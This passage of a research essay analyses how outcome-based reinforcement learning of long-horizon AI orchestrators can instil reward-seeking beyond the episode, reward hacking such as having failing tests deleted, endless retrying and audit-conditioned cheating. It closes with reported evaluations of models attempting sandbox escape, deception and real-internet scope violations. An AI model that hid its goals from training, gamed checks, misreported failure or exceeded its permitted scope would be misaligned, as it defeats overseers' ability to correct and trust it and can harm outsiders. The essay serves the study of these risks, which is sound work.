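Longer episodes also make a model harder to trust even if it cares only about the present episode. Carlsmith points out that such a model may pretend to be better behaved than it is if people would otherwise shut it down or modify it before the episode ends. It gains little by this in an episode lasting minutes, but over a month its behaviour could closely resemble that of a model with much longer plans.

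### Long-term aims from short episodes

Some goals take too long to score. A company that wants its payments code to be easy to maintain in five years cannot wait five years to update the model. It could instead have a senior engineer score each repair after a day on how likely the code is to stay easy to maintain.

A model could do well under this scoring by writing code that will impress the engineer, or by caring about the state of the code in five years. If training produces the second kind of model, the company has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, even though nothing after the first day affects an update. Carlsmith notes that one could describe this as deliberately causing a model to learn a goal other than the one its reward measures.

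The scoring resembles the approval in MONA, except that the engineer can look at the first day's results. Because the score is still a forecast, the engineer may not be able to tell code that anyone can maintain from code that only this orchestrator can maintain. A score given after five years would reflect the difference. Carlsmith thinks noise like this in the scores raises the risk of accidentally instilling a harmful long-term goal. The engineer's forecast, rather than the episode's length, now limits how far ahead the model learns to look.

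Developers already do something like this when they train models to be harmless. In Carlsmith's example, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. The training episode may be a single conversation, but the developer wants the model to care about harm that happens long after it ends.

He doubts that long-term work always requires a model with long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI for a plan, then for each next step. If the person can recognise good steps but not think of them, an AI that cares only about approval of its next step could still help them make the money. An orchestrator could manage a year-long project in the same way, with a reviewer approving each assignment.

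Carlsmith lists several reasons why this might fail. People may be unable to judge the steps in the tasks that matter most, developers may be unable to control which goals a model ends up with, and a short-term system may be easy to turn into a long-term one. Training directly on long-term goals may also work better, and he expects that people may do it anyway.

Developers could also build agents from separately trained parts and let users set the long-term goals. Carlsmith's analysis applies less directly to these systems, but he says it still applies to a language-model agent trained end to end. Moonshot's orchestrator is somewhere in between, because its subagents are frozen but it learns from the result of the whole job.

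### Reward-seeking within and beyond the episode

If training produces a model that wants reward for its own sake, that model might want reward only in the current episode, or for every model instance that shares its weights. The second kind of model has reason to cooperate with other instances, hide misbehaviour and stay in use.

What a model learns before reinforcement learning may favour the broader version. People usually refer to an AI by its model name, as if all its instances were one thing, and developers then train the model to keep a consistent character across conversations. In one experiment, researchers built a model to exhibit reward hacking, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier, although the classifier would never examine that episode. Because the researchers built the model to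 behave badly, this is only weak evidence about ordinary training.

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards caring only about the present episode when one episode affects another. For example, some developers train models to report honestly, in a separate episode, how they did an earlier task. A model that wants reward across episodes may hide a hack so that developers do not fix it. It will then score worse on the report than a model that cares only about the present episode, which would confess.

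Joint projects can have a similar effect. In an invented example, instance A repairs the currency code and instance B repairs the receipts. A could spend some of its time tidying a file they both use, which would help B more than it would hurt A.

| What A does | A's part succeeds | B's part succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only on its own part | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Tidies the shared file first | 80% | 80% | 64% |

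If each instance earns reward only for its own part, training discourages A from helping B. Developers may well choose this kind of reward, because a score for one part is less noisy than a score for the whole project. If the reward depends on both parts, training encourages A to help, and B's work becomes part of A's episode. A reply to Carlsmith's essay suggests roughly this definition of an episode: everything between an action and its reward, so that an episode covers a region of space as well as a period of time.

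In Moonshot's training, only the orchestrator learns, and it is scored on the whole job. The pressure against helping would therefore not arise within a job, but it could arise between orchestrators working on the same code if each were scored on its own job.

If episodes never affect one another, training does little to remove a desire for reward beyond the episode, because acting on that desire doesn't lower the model's reward. If episodes do affect one another, training can narrow the desire to the present episode, or the model can learn to hide it by acting as if it cared only about that episode. Hiding it requires the model to understand its training and plan around it.

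Some considerations favour the narrow version. Thinking about other episodes takes time away from the task. A model with the broader desire may also make serious mistakes, such as wrongly believing that training is over. And the two desires are so similar that a small change to the weights might turn the broad one into the narrow one.

Developers may end up selecting models that hide a broad desire, because these models try to pass pre-release tests. A model that seeks reward already has to think about how people assess it, which is much of what it needs to hide such a desire. Its desires might also broaden after release, for instance through notes that one instance leaves for another.

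One tentative estimate from 2026, covering only reward-seeking models in the near future, gives 55 per cent to models that seek reward within the episode, 20 per cent to those that seek it beyond the episode without protecting that desire from training, and 25 per cent to those that do protect it. The 55 per cent figure rests partly on the expectation that near-future models will be poor at protecting their goals and that there will be some contact between episodes during training. A developer who keeps episodes completely separate should therefore give less than 55 per cent to models that seek reward within the episode.

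### When one job affects the next

A developer can easily let one training episode affect later ones, for example by running many jobs on the same copy of the payments code without resetting it, or by letting the orchestrator keep notes from one job to the next. The orchestrator could then do somewhat worse on the current job to make later ones easier.

Carlsmith describes the simplest version. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 30 days, an agent that always takes the point earns 30, while one that always gives earns 290, since the last day's gift arrives too late to count. If the trainer scores each day separately, taking earns one point more than giving. If the trainer scores the month as a whole, always giving scores much higher. The incentivized episode for the same agent with the same options is therefore a day under daily scoring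 and a month under monthly scoring.

Day-by-day scoring might teach giving anyway, since agents that give leave richer successors. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested a similar game in which an agent plays against its own previous move, with γ set to 0 so that only the present reward counted.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
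|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Always defecting earns −1/2 per round, and always cooperating earns 0. The basic policy-gradient method almost always learned to defect, as its short horizon implies. Each update credits the current reward to the current move, including any benefit that came from the previous move.

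Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and then usually picks the highest, behaved differently. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The cause is a confusion about credit. The agent cannot see its previous move, and it tends to repeat itself, so cooperation usually follows cooperation. Suppose the previous move matches the present one in a share ρ (rho) of rounds, for both moves. The average rewards are then

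defecting: 1/2 − ρ

cooperating: ρ − 1

If ρ is one half, defecting averages 0 and cooperating averages −1/2, so the agent learns to defect. If ρ is above three quarters, cooperating averages more, because the agent credits cooperation with a reward that its earlier cooperation produced.

Adding selection between agents to each agent's own learning can also lengthen the horizon. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, replacing the worst fifth of each group of agents with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Although each agent still learned with γ at 0, the groups often learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and the intervals were short. Agents that had cooperated had higher scores, so the selection step copied them.

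The same could happen with orchestrators. A company might train several versions, each on its own copy of the payments code, score every job separately and keep the version that performs best at the end of the month. The job scores give no credit for leaving useful notes, and may penalise the time it takes, but choosing between versions favours those that left notes. It would also favour a version that left itself a hidden login, if the login made later jobs easier. Carlsmith cautions that this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from training updates, because it involves far fewer choices.

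Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article used the site more. The recommender could improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its users until they became easier to predict. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but who used the site and what interested them also changed faster. Among recommenders with low accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. It caused more only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, so a test on a weak model could miss the effect.

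Starting every job from a clean copy and deleting the notes would prevent the orchestrator from putting effort into later jobs. But it would also remove the situations in which wanting reward beyond the episode lowers the model's reward within it, so training would no longer discourage that desire.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of investing without separating the episodes. Their method, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner collects any benefit it leaves behind. In the cooperation game, this reduced cooperation to near the level of ordinary training in most settings, though cooperation still reached up to 20 per cent with ten learners and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

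## Sparse reward across many delegated steps

The length of an episode limits how far ahead an outcome reward can encourage a model to plan. Even within that limit, a single score at the end gives very little information about any one call, which slows the learning of long plans. The score also doesn't depend on how the model reached the result, so training can reinforce any plan that works, including ones the developer would reject.

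### How little one score reveals about twenty delegations

Suppose a job needs twenty delegations to all succeed, and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The job then succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 35.8 per cent, of the time. If the orchestrator learns to write one of the twenty assignments better, so that this delegation succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the job's success rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, to 37.4 per cent.

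A trainer could test the new assignment by running n episodes with each version and comparing the success rates, p₁ and p₂. The difference reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for telling a real effect from luck, when

n = 4 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With final scores this takes about 8,100 episodes per version. If the trainer scores the delegation itself, so that p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.99, it takes about 144. The gap grows quickly with the length of the job:

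| Delegations in the job | Job succeeds | Gain from improving one delegation | Episodes per version, using final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4 points | 144 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 3.3 points | 1,250 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 1.5 points | 8,100 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.32 points | 55,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.025 points | 770,000 |

Real training uses episodes more efficiently than this test, because each episode contributes to the updates for all twenty calls. The noise in each call's update still grows as the job gets longer. Zhang argues informally that a shared final score gives a weaker signal per decision as runs get longer, but gives no rate because it depends on the task.

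A habit that affects every call shows up in the outcome after far fewer episodes. Suppose the orchestrator learns to name the files and failing tests in every assignment, and this raises the success rate of each of its twenty delegations from 95 to 99 per cent. The job then succeeds 81.8 per cent of the time, and about seven episodes per version are enough to show the improvement. Outcome reward can therefore teach a general habit quickly, long before it teaches the orchestrator that one unusual job needs the receipts repaired before the currency code. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) probably shows most such habits some of the time already, so early training is likely to make them more frequent before it builds any new ability to plan.

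A method like Moonshot's gets no signal from the outcome when every attempt at a job fails. With eight attempts at each job, all eight fail about 3 per cent of the time when the job has twenty delegations, 53 per cent when it has fifty, and 95 per cent when it has a hundred. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an outcome-only reward produced no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the model's score on unseen test items drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. With an exact reward for the process, the same starting model reached 0.871 on average.

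### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a model that builds an answer from N choices with k options each. The one correct answer earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, training can raise that probability close to 1, but the number of answers the trainer has to score grows in proportion to 1/α.

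Training on final success alone is practical if the base model gives the correct answer one time in a hundred. If the model does no better than guessing among k options at each of N steps, its success rate α is k⁻ᴺ. An orchestrator that must choose correctly among ten possible assignments twenty times in a row would succeed by guessing once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the reward instead checks after each choice whether the answer is right so far, the number of attempts needed grows with N × k, which is 200 here.

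Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no other method that learns only from final scores can do much better. Better pre-training does not remove the barrier either, because enough worked examples to get a model past it would by themselves bring its error down to about the level the trainer wanted.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that only the model's last layer learns, that each question has exactly one correct answer, that some setting of the weights separates right choices from wrong ones by a clear margin, and that the rewards, including those for partial answers, are never mistaken. A repair job, by contrast, has many acceptable solutions, so an untrained orchestrator is more likely to find one by luck. The proof also describes the hardest problems that fit its assumptions, and ordinary work may be much easier.

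The experiments show the effect in a small artificial task and suggest it in a real model. In the artificial task, the base model answered four of 32 groups of questions correctly less than once in 10¹² attempts. Training with outcome reward left accuracy near zero on all four, while process reward improved the average. A second experiment compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The trained model did better on most problems, but neither version solved the hardest ones. With only 64 samples per problem, the experiment can't show whether the model would never solve those problems or would solve them once in a thousand tries.

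Other work on mathematics and programming has found similar results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that outcome-trained models' reasoning was already within what their base models could produce, and that the range of problems they could solve often narrowed during training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary outcome training lowered this share by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they added a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher, for problems at the edge of each model's ability, and then continued with outcome reward, the share rose 9.8 points above that of the base models.

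There is also evidence that models can learn long problems from outcome reward without a teacher. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small network that must apply a series of operations in the right order. Past a certain length, the gradient from a final score becomes exponentially small. Training on a mix of short and long problems avoids this, because a network that has mastered short problems occasionally solves slightly longer ones and can learn from those successes. Progress is steady if the lengths rise smoothly, but large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus that end in sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues observed both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers with more and more digits.

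*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found similar plateaus and jumps in two language models on programming tasks, and interpreted them as the models discovering new procedures. In one run, continued training eventually made performance collapse.

These findings are compatible. The barrier applies to problems the model almost never solves, and training on progressively harder tasks changes the model before it reaches them. A developer could start an orchestrator on jobs with two delegations and move on to four, eight and sixteen. But Huang and colleagues assume that the network can already do each single step, and that a wrong route almost never ends in the right answer. Real orchestrators often meet the first assumption, but the second fails in the payments repair, where deleting tests is wrong but still earns a passing score.

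### Why shortcuts are easier to learn than improvements

Suppose a careless assignment leads a subagent to delete the failing tests, which raises the pass rate of the twenty-delegation job from 35.8 to 90 per cent. Detecting this difference takes about five episodes per version, compared with 8,100 for the improvement from the better-written assignment. Large jumps in the final score are therefore much easier to detect than small, legitimate improvements, and the largest available jump often comes from avoiding the work.

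Longer jobs widen this gap. Honest success becomes rarer with every delegation, but a shortcut that skips the whole chain works as well with a hundred delegations as with five, and the orchestrator only has to try it occasionally.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which studies shortcuts on science benchmarks, offers a related conjecture about why a model that cannot derive an answer may guess one and check whether it fits. If training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing earns more reward on average than giving up, and an answer found by search earns as much as a derived one. The paper does not claim to have shown that training causes this behaviour, and proposes a controlled training experiment to test whether it does.

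### Shaping, and a means that becomes an end

Developers can make up for a sparse score by rewarding progress along the way. Moonshot, for example, used temporary rewards to prevent serial collapse, but these created a risk of spurious parallelism.

There is a form of reward shaping that avoids this kind of exploitation. The trainer gives every situation s a number Φ(s) (phi) for how promising it is, and pays

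γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Entering a promising situation earns a payment, and leaving it costs one, so going round in circles earns nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with this construction, which leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged.

Potential-based reward shaping doesn't help a method that compares whole attempts. If the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential Φ is 0 when the job ends, the shaping rewards in one attempt add up to −Φ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting situation. Every attempt at the same job starts from s₁, so this total is always the same and cancels when the trainer subtracts the average. The shaping rewards can help only if the trainer credits each action with the rewards that follow it, and then they work like subtracting an average score. A developer who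 scores whole attempts, as Moonshot does, can therefore benefit only from extra rewards that can change which strategy is best.

Marklund and colleagues show how badly that can go with an agent that moves between three states: a common state where it spends most of its time, an instrumental goal it must pass through, and the terminal goal that people want. For an orchestrator that maintains a payments system indefinitely, these could be waiting, preparing a repair and delivering it. At each step while it waits, there is a 1 per cent chance that it can start preparing a repair. It loses 1 point for each step it spends preparing. It can then deliver the repair, which earns 100 points, and go back to waiting.

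A developer who wants to encourage repairs scores each step of preparation as +5 instead of −1. The orchestrator can move on to delivery or stay in preparation:

| Strategy | True reward per step | Developer's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, deliver, return to waiting | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in preparation for ever | −1 | 5 |

Training on the developer's score produces an orchestrator that prepares forever, which is the worst strategy available. Any score above about 0.99 for preparation has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the value of delivery.

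Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value, where value is the reward a state is expected to lead to later. They prove that, in their example, mixing even a little value into the reward produces the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They expect problems beyond this example when the states people want are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in or return to.

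The mixture can arise without deliberate shaping. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream to be healthy, despite disliking vegetables. A system that learns rewards from such choices and treats each one as a sign of immediate enjoyment will reward eating vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by where they are likely to lead, a common method of reward learning recovers the value of each state instead of its reward.

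They point to an agent that was trained on such a learned reward to play the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder. They also describe a hypothetical agent that people want to shut down. If it earns some reward for each step towards shutdown, taking those steps becomes a goal in itself, so unlike the coffee-fetcher, it has a reason to stay on just to keep taking them.

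The proof covers only the three-state example, in which the agent runs indefinitely. A step limit restricts how much an orchestrator can gain by staying put, and rewarding each intermediate goal only once would remove the gain from repeating it. Neither measure prevents an orchestrator from choosing intermediate goals that are easy to reach and useless.

### Milestones and branching rollouts

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses milestones but doesn't reward the model for reaching them. The trainer credits a proposed milestone according to how the runs that follow it end, so the milestone remains a means to completing the task. The reward also depends on how many runs support the estimate. By the paper's formula, a decision earns 0.83 if the one run that follows it succeeds, and 0.996 if four out of four succeed.

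Those runs come from branching the job at the decision. When Liu and colleagues used independent attempts instead, the score fell by 3.5 points on mathematics, 4.2 on tasks in simulated environments, and 4.2 on research questions (from 14.2 to 10.0).

Branching removes the noise from earlier steps but not from later ones. Suppose the first nineteen delegations in the twenty-delegation job have succeeded and the trainer branches at the last. Comparing two versions of that assignment takes about 144 runs of each version. Branching at the tenth delegation takes about 3,400 runs of each, and branching at the first still takes 8,100. Early decisions, such as how to divide the job, benefit least from branching, and they may matter most.

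Branching still assigns credit from the final score, so it rewards a step only for its effect on that score. It also does not remove shortcuts. If one branch deletes the tests and another repairs the code, the comparison shows more clearly than before that deleting the tests raises the score.

*VICT* (2026) uses the structure of the final check instead. An action gets extra credit only if an observable link connects it to an item in that check. For example, an edit to the receipts code could earn extra credit because a receipts test depends on it. This gives finer information without a separate judge, but only about what the check covers.

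### Learned critics and judges of single steps

A critic is a model that estimates how well a job will turn out from a given point. It could show that the fourth delegation lowered the chance of success even though the job succeeded. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes judging each action after the episode, when the result is known. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its work and cites the turns it considers critical. The trainer compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts and gives them more weight. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps, in a mix that depends on how improbable the model's words were at each step.

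These methods mainly redistribute credit from the final score, so any loopholes in that score remain. A critic causes a further problem if the trainer rewards the model for actions the critic rates highly. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues that rewarded agents according to how much better each action was than the best strategy's average result from that point. This reward does not change the best strategy if the estimate is perfect, but the agents did poorly with an approximate one.

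Some methods go further and use a judge to reward each step on its own merits. *TRCA* (2026) scores an agent's steps against a rubric and uses those scores as the main learning signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a judge may reward steps that merely look plausible.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes several ways models exploited such rewards on multi-step problems. When the reward was 40 per cent average step score and 60 per cent overall verdict, the model wrote more and more steps. Under another method, the model learned to put everything into a single step. In a third case, where a judge gave one verdict on the whole response, the model failed the problem it was given but received full marks by adding another problem that it had already solved.

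Training against a language-model judge can still work well. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, it reached 0.865, close to the 0.871 from the exact reward. Other checkers failed because they tested only whether the steps were sufficient, so the model could add unnecessary steps without penalty. The paper concludes that a lenient checker does harm when the model can reach the behaviour that the checker tolerates.

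*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a step judge on an agent that edits video. When the judge's scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising, but the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. The agent ran out of turns before finishing in 44.1 per cent of its attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent under outcome reward alone. Reducing the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed most of this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three kinds of task, against 0.559 with outcome reward alone. On another kind, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, against 0.050 with outcome reward alone.

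Moonshot fades out its extra rewards in the same way. Zhang notes that developers set the weights on such rewards by hand, and found no work that adjusts them automatically. Zhang also hypothesizes that methods with many extra rewards may show smaller gains because models have more to exploit.

### When sparse reward increases goal pursuit

Outcome reward credits steps only for their results, so it pushes a model towards consequentialist goal pursuit more directly than a reward for individual steps does. But if the orchestrator almost never succeeds honestly and has no shortcut within reach, this push is close to zero, and the orchestrator keeps doing what it learned from imitation. In that case, making the reward sparser or the task longer weakens the push.

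The pressure rises once the model sometimes succeeds, whether because the base model is strong, the tasks get harder gradually, or the model has found a shortcut. In the last case, sparse reward favours the shortcut over doing the work honestly, and more strongly as jobs get longer.

Adding rewards for individual steps does not reliably reduce the pressure to pursue long-horizon goals. If the trainer sums these rewards over the episode, the orchestrator still gains by setting up later rewards, and it now has a clearer signal to learn from. Approving individual steps reduces the pressure only if the trainer also stops later rewards from counting toward earlier steps. Temporary shaping rewards may even increase the pressure in the end, because they get the model to the point where it can learn from outcome reward alone.

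The pressure also has to produce more than a fixed habit, because an orchestrator that always has the tests deleted is not yet choosing actions for their expected results. Suppose the company audits half the repairs, announces which ones in the instructions, and scores an audited repair 0 if tests are missing. Deleting the tests then earns reward in some jobs but not in others, so an orchestrator that first works out whether anyone will look scores higher than one that always deletes them or always keeps them. With varied jobs like these, outcome reward favours orchestrators that choose actions by their consequences. None of the studies above varied how sparse an orchestrator's reward was and then tested whether it chose actions this way, so the conclusion rests on the theory and arithmetic.

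## Retrying, rerouting and stopping after failure

The effect of outcome reward is easier to see in how an orchestrator responds to failure than in what it does when a job goes well. In the payments repair, one subagent ran out of time, and the orchestrator gave its part to a new subagent with a narrower instruction. If that attempt had also failed, the orchestrator could have tried again, looked for another way to make the tests pass, or told the engineer that part of the system still did not work. Rewarding only final success never favours reporting the failure honestly.

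### What one more attempt is worth

Suppose a subagent has a 20 per cent chance of repairing the unfinished part, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. With p as the chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

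If the final score ignores failed attempts, an eleventh attempt costs nothing and can only help.

An attempt that ends in an honest report of failure scores 0. Moonshot's method compares all attempts at the same job, so this attempt gets a negative update if any other succeeded and no update if none did. Training therefore makes such reports rarer, even when the orchestrator was right to stop.

Each failure is also evidence that the job cannot be done. If one job in ten is impossible and each attempt at the others has a 20 per cent chance of success, then after ten failures the chance that the job is impossible has risen from 10 to 51 per cent, and after twenty it is 91 per cent. Outcome reward still gives the orchestrator no reason to stop, because another attempt cannot lower its score.

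A developer can change that by charging a cost L for each attempt, much as AOrchestra's stated objective does, and by giving a credit h for an honest report of failure. Trying once more, and reporting honestly if the attempt fails, earns p + (1 − p)h − L. Reporting now earns h. The difference is p(1 − h) − L, so one more attempt pays while

p(1 − h) > L

The table compares an honest attempt, which works 20 per cent of the time, with an unintended shortcut, such as having the failing tests deleted, which works 60 per cent of the time. L is 0.05.

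| Credit for honest failure (h) | Gain from one more honest attempt | Gain from trying the shortcut | Lowest chance of success at which an attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.15 | +0.55 | 5% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 10% |
| 0.8 | −0.01 | +0.07 | 25% |
| 0.95 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 100% |

With h at 0.8, an honest retry is no longer worthwhile, because its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the shortcut still is, because its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The credit discourages the attempts least likely to work, and in a job that has already failed several times those are usually the honest ones. Raising h to 0.95 makes the shortcut not worthwhile either, but then the orchestrator gets the most reward by reporting failure before trying anything.

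Credit for honesty is more effective when the developer also checks for shortcuts. Suppose the job is impossible to do honestly, and a shortcut scores 0 if the developer catches it. With h at 0.8, the developer has to catch only 12 per cent of the shortcuts that would otherwise have worked to make an honest report the better choice. With no credit, the developer has to catch 92 per cent, because an orchestrator that would score 0 for honesty loses almost nothing by cheating.

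Delegation makes it easier for an orchestrator to persist. Moonshot's limit on critical steps counts only the slowest subagent in a group, so giving the same part to ten subagents at once uses no more of the limit than giving it to one. If each subagent independently has a 20 per cent chance of success, using ten raises the chance to 89 per cent, provided the orchestrator can tell which result is good.

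Delegation can also produce a shortcut that the orchestrator never asked for. Suppose the job is impossible, and a stuck subagent deletes the failing tests 5 per cent of the time and otherwise honestly reports failure. An orchestrator that accepts the first report passes the final check in 5 per cent of such jobs. With up to ten assignments it passes in 40 per cent, and with up to twenty, 64 per cent. Even if every assignment is careful and honest, retrying works as a search for a subagent that cheats, and outcome reward reinforces the retrying.

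### Training the decision to stop

Per-call imitation does not create this pressure towards endless retrying. If an engineer gives up after half of all failures, an orchestrator that copies the engineer's calls learns to do the same, though that may be too soon for some jobs and too late for others. If the engineer's records include the signs that a job was impossible, the orchestrator can learn to recognise impossible jobs too.

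This changes if the developer keeps only the successful episodes. That removes every episode that ended in an honest report of failure, and in the remaining episodes the engineer responded to every failure by trying again. An orchestrator that copies those examples perfectly learns never to stop after a failure.

As of May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method dedicated to the decision to stop. Training on the final score still affects that decision, because the choice to end a job gets the same credit from the score as every other choice.

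In September 2026 Anthropic described a training method that nearly fills the gap, though for single agents. It makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This avoids the problem in the last row of the table above, because the model is rewarded for stopping only when the trainer knows that no honest attempt can succeed.

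Anthropic trained one version of its Mythos 5 model with a few early tasks of this kind and one without them. Training for the version without them also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found that version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake. The trade-off resembles the one Moonshot described for K3, where training for long, difficult tasks went along with a readiness to make decisions the user had not expected.

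A later experiment supports Anthropic's change of mind. The company took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of alignment tasks. It then tested the model in twelve simulated scenarios that tempt it into biased reasoning, meaning explaining away a rule or a warning sign to carry on. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. This is only indirect evidence that developers can train the decision to stop, because the extra tasks taught more than stopping and the grade measures reasoning, not how often the model stopped.

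Models may also falsely report that a task can't be done. A classifier flagged some Mythos 5 training episodes for milder forms of biased reasoning, and 18.6 per cent of those involved a made-up excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

### Tests on blocked and impossible tasks

If outcome reward teaches persistence, models should look for unintended routes most often when the intended one is blocked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about catastrophic risk from AI, includes two benchmarks with opposite results. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by departing from the written specification, more capable models generally cheated more, though Claude models were an exception. On SpecBench,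 which gives coding agents long tasks, more capable models cheated less.

The retry arithmetic is one way to reconcile them. Greater ability raises the chance that an honest attempt works and also the chance that a shortcut works. The honest attempt gains more on tasks that a better model can finish honestly, but on impossible tasks its chance of success stays at zero and only the shortcut becomes more likely to work. The same reasoning fits a finding in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which Rogero cites, that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

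Models can cheat at high rates on hard tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode task set. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained hidden tests on one task and hidden source code on another. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same software tasks, and METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability. These tasks measure skill, and METR did not set out to make them impossible, so the rates do not show how often models cheated because they were stuck.

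When Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried to get the same result with other commands. The team also trained models with and without a blocker for reward hacking and plotted their scores on a software-repair benchmark during training. Rogero treats the comparison as some evidence that successful cheating during training reinforces more cheating. This support is modest because benchmark scores measure cheating only indirectly.

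Anthropic measured the behaviour more directly by simulating tasks with no permitted solution. In the first scenario, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, from a simulated network, and could only get it by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second scenario, the model had to do ordinary software work that it could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

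| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out on the flag task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of its flag runs, so a model that stays within one kind of limit may still violate another.

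Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as real-world rates. Another AI system ran each simulated scenario and tried to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake.

### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents do not have that weakness, though they are few. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them flag tasks on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive, giving the models access to the open internet and running them with some safety filters off.

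XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten of 122 runs, across seven models, a model took actions outside the permitted scope on the real internet. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did.

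A set-up error was part of the cause. Some tasks could only be solved through a part of the network that the instructions put off limits. Mythos 5 received such instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that tasks with no apparent solution had pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The institute had also thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training to leave real people alone.

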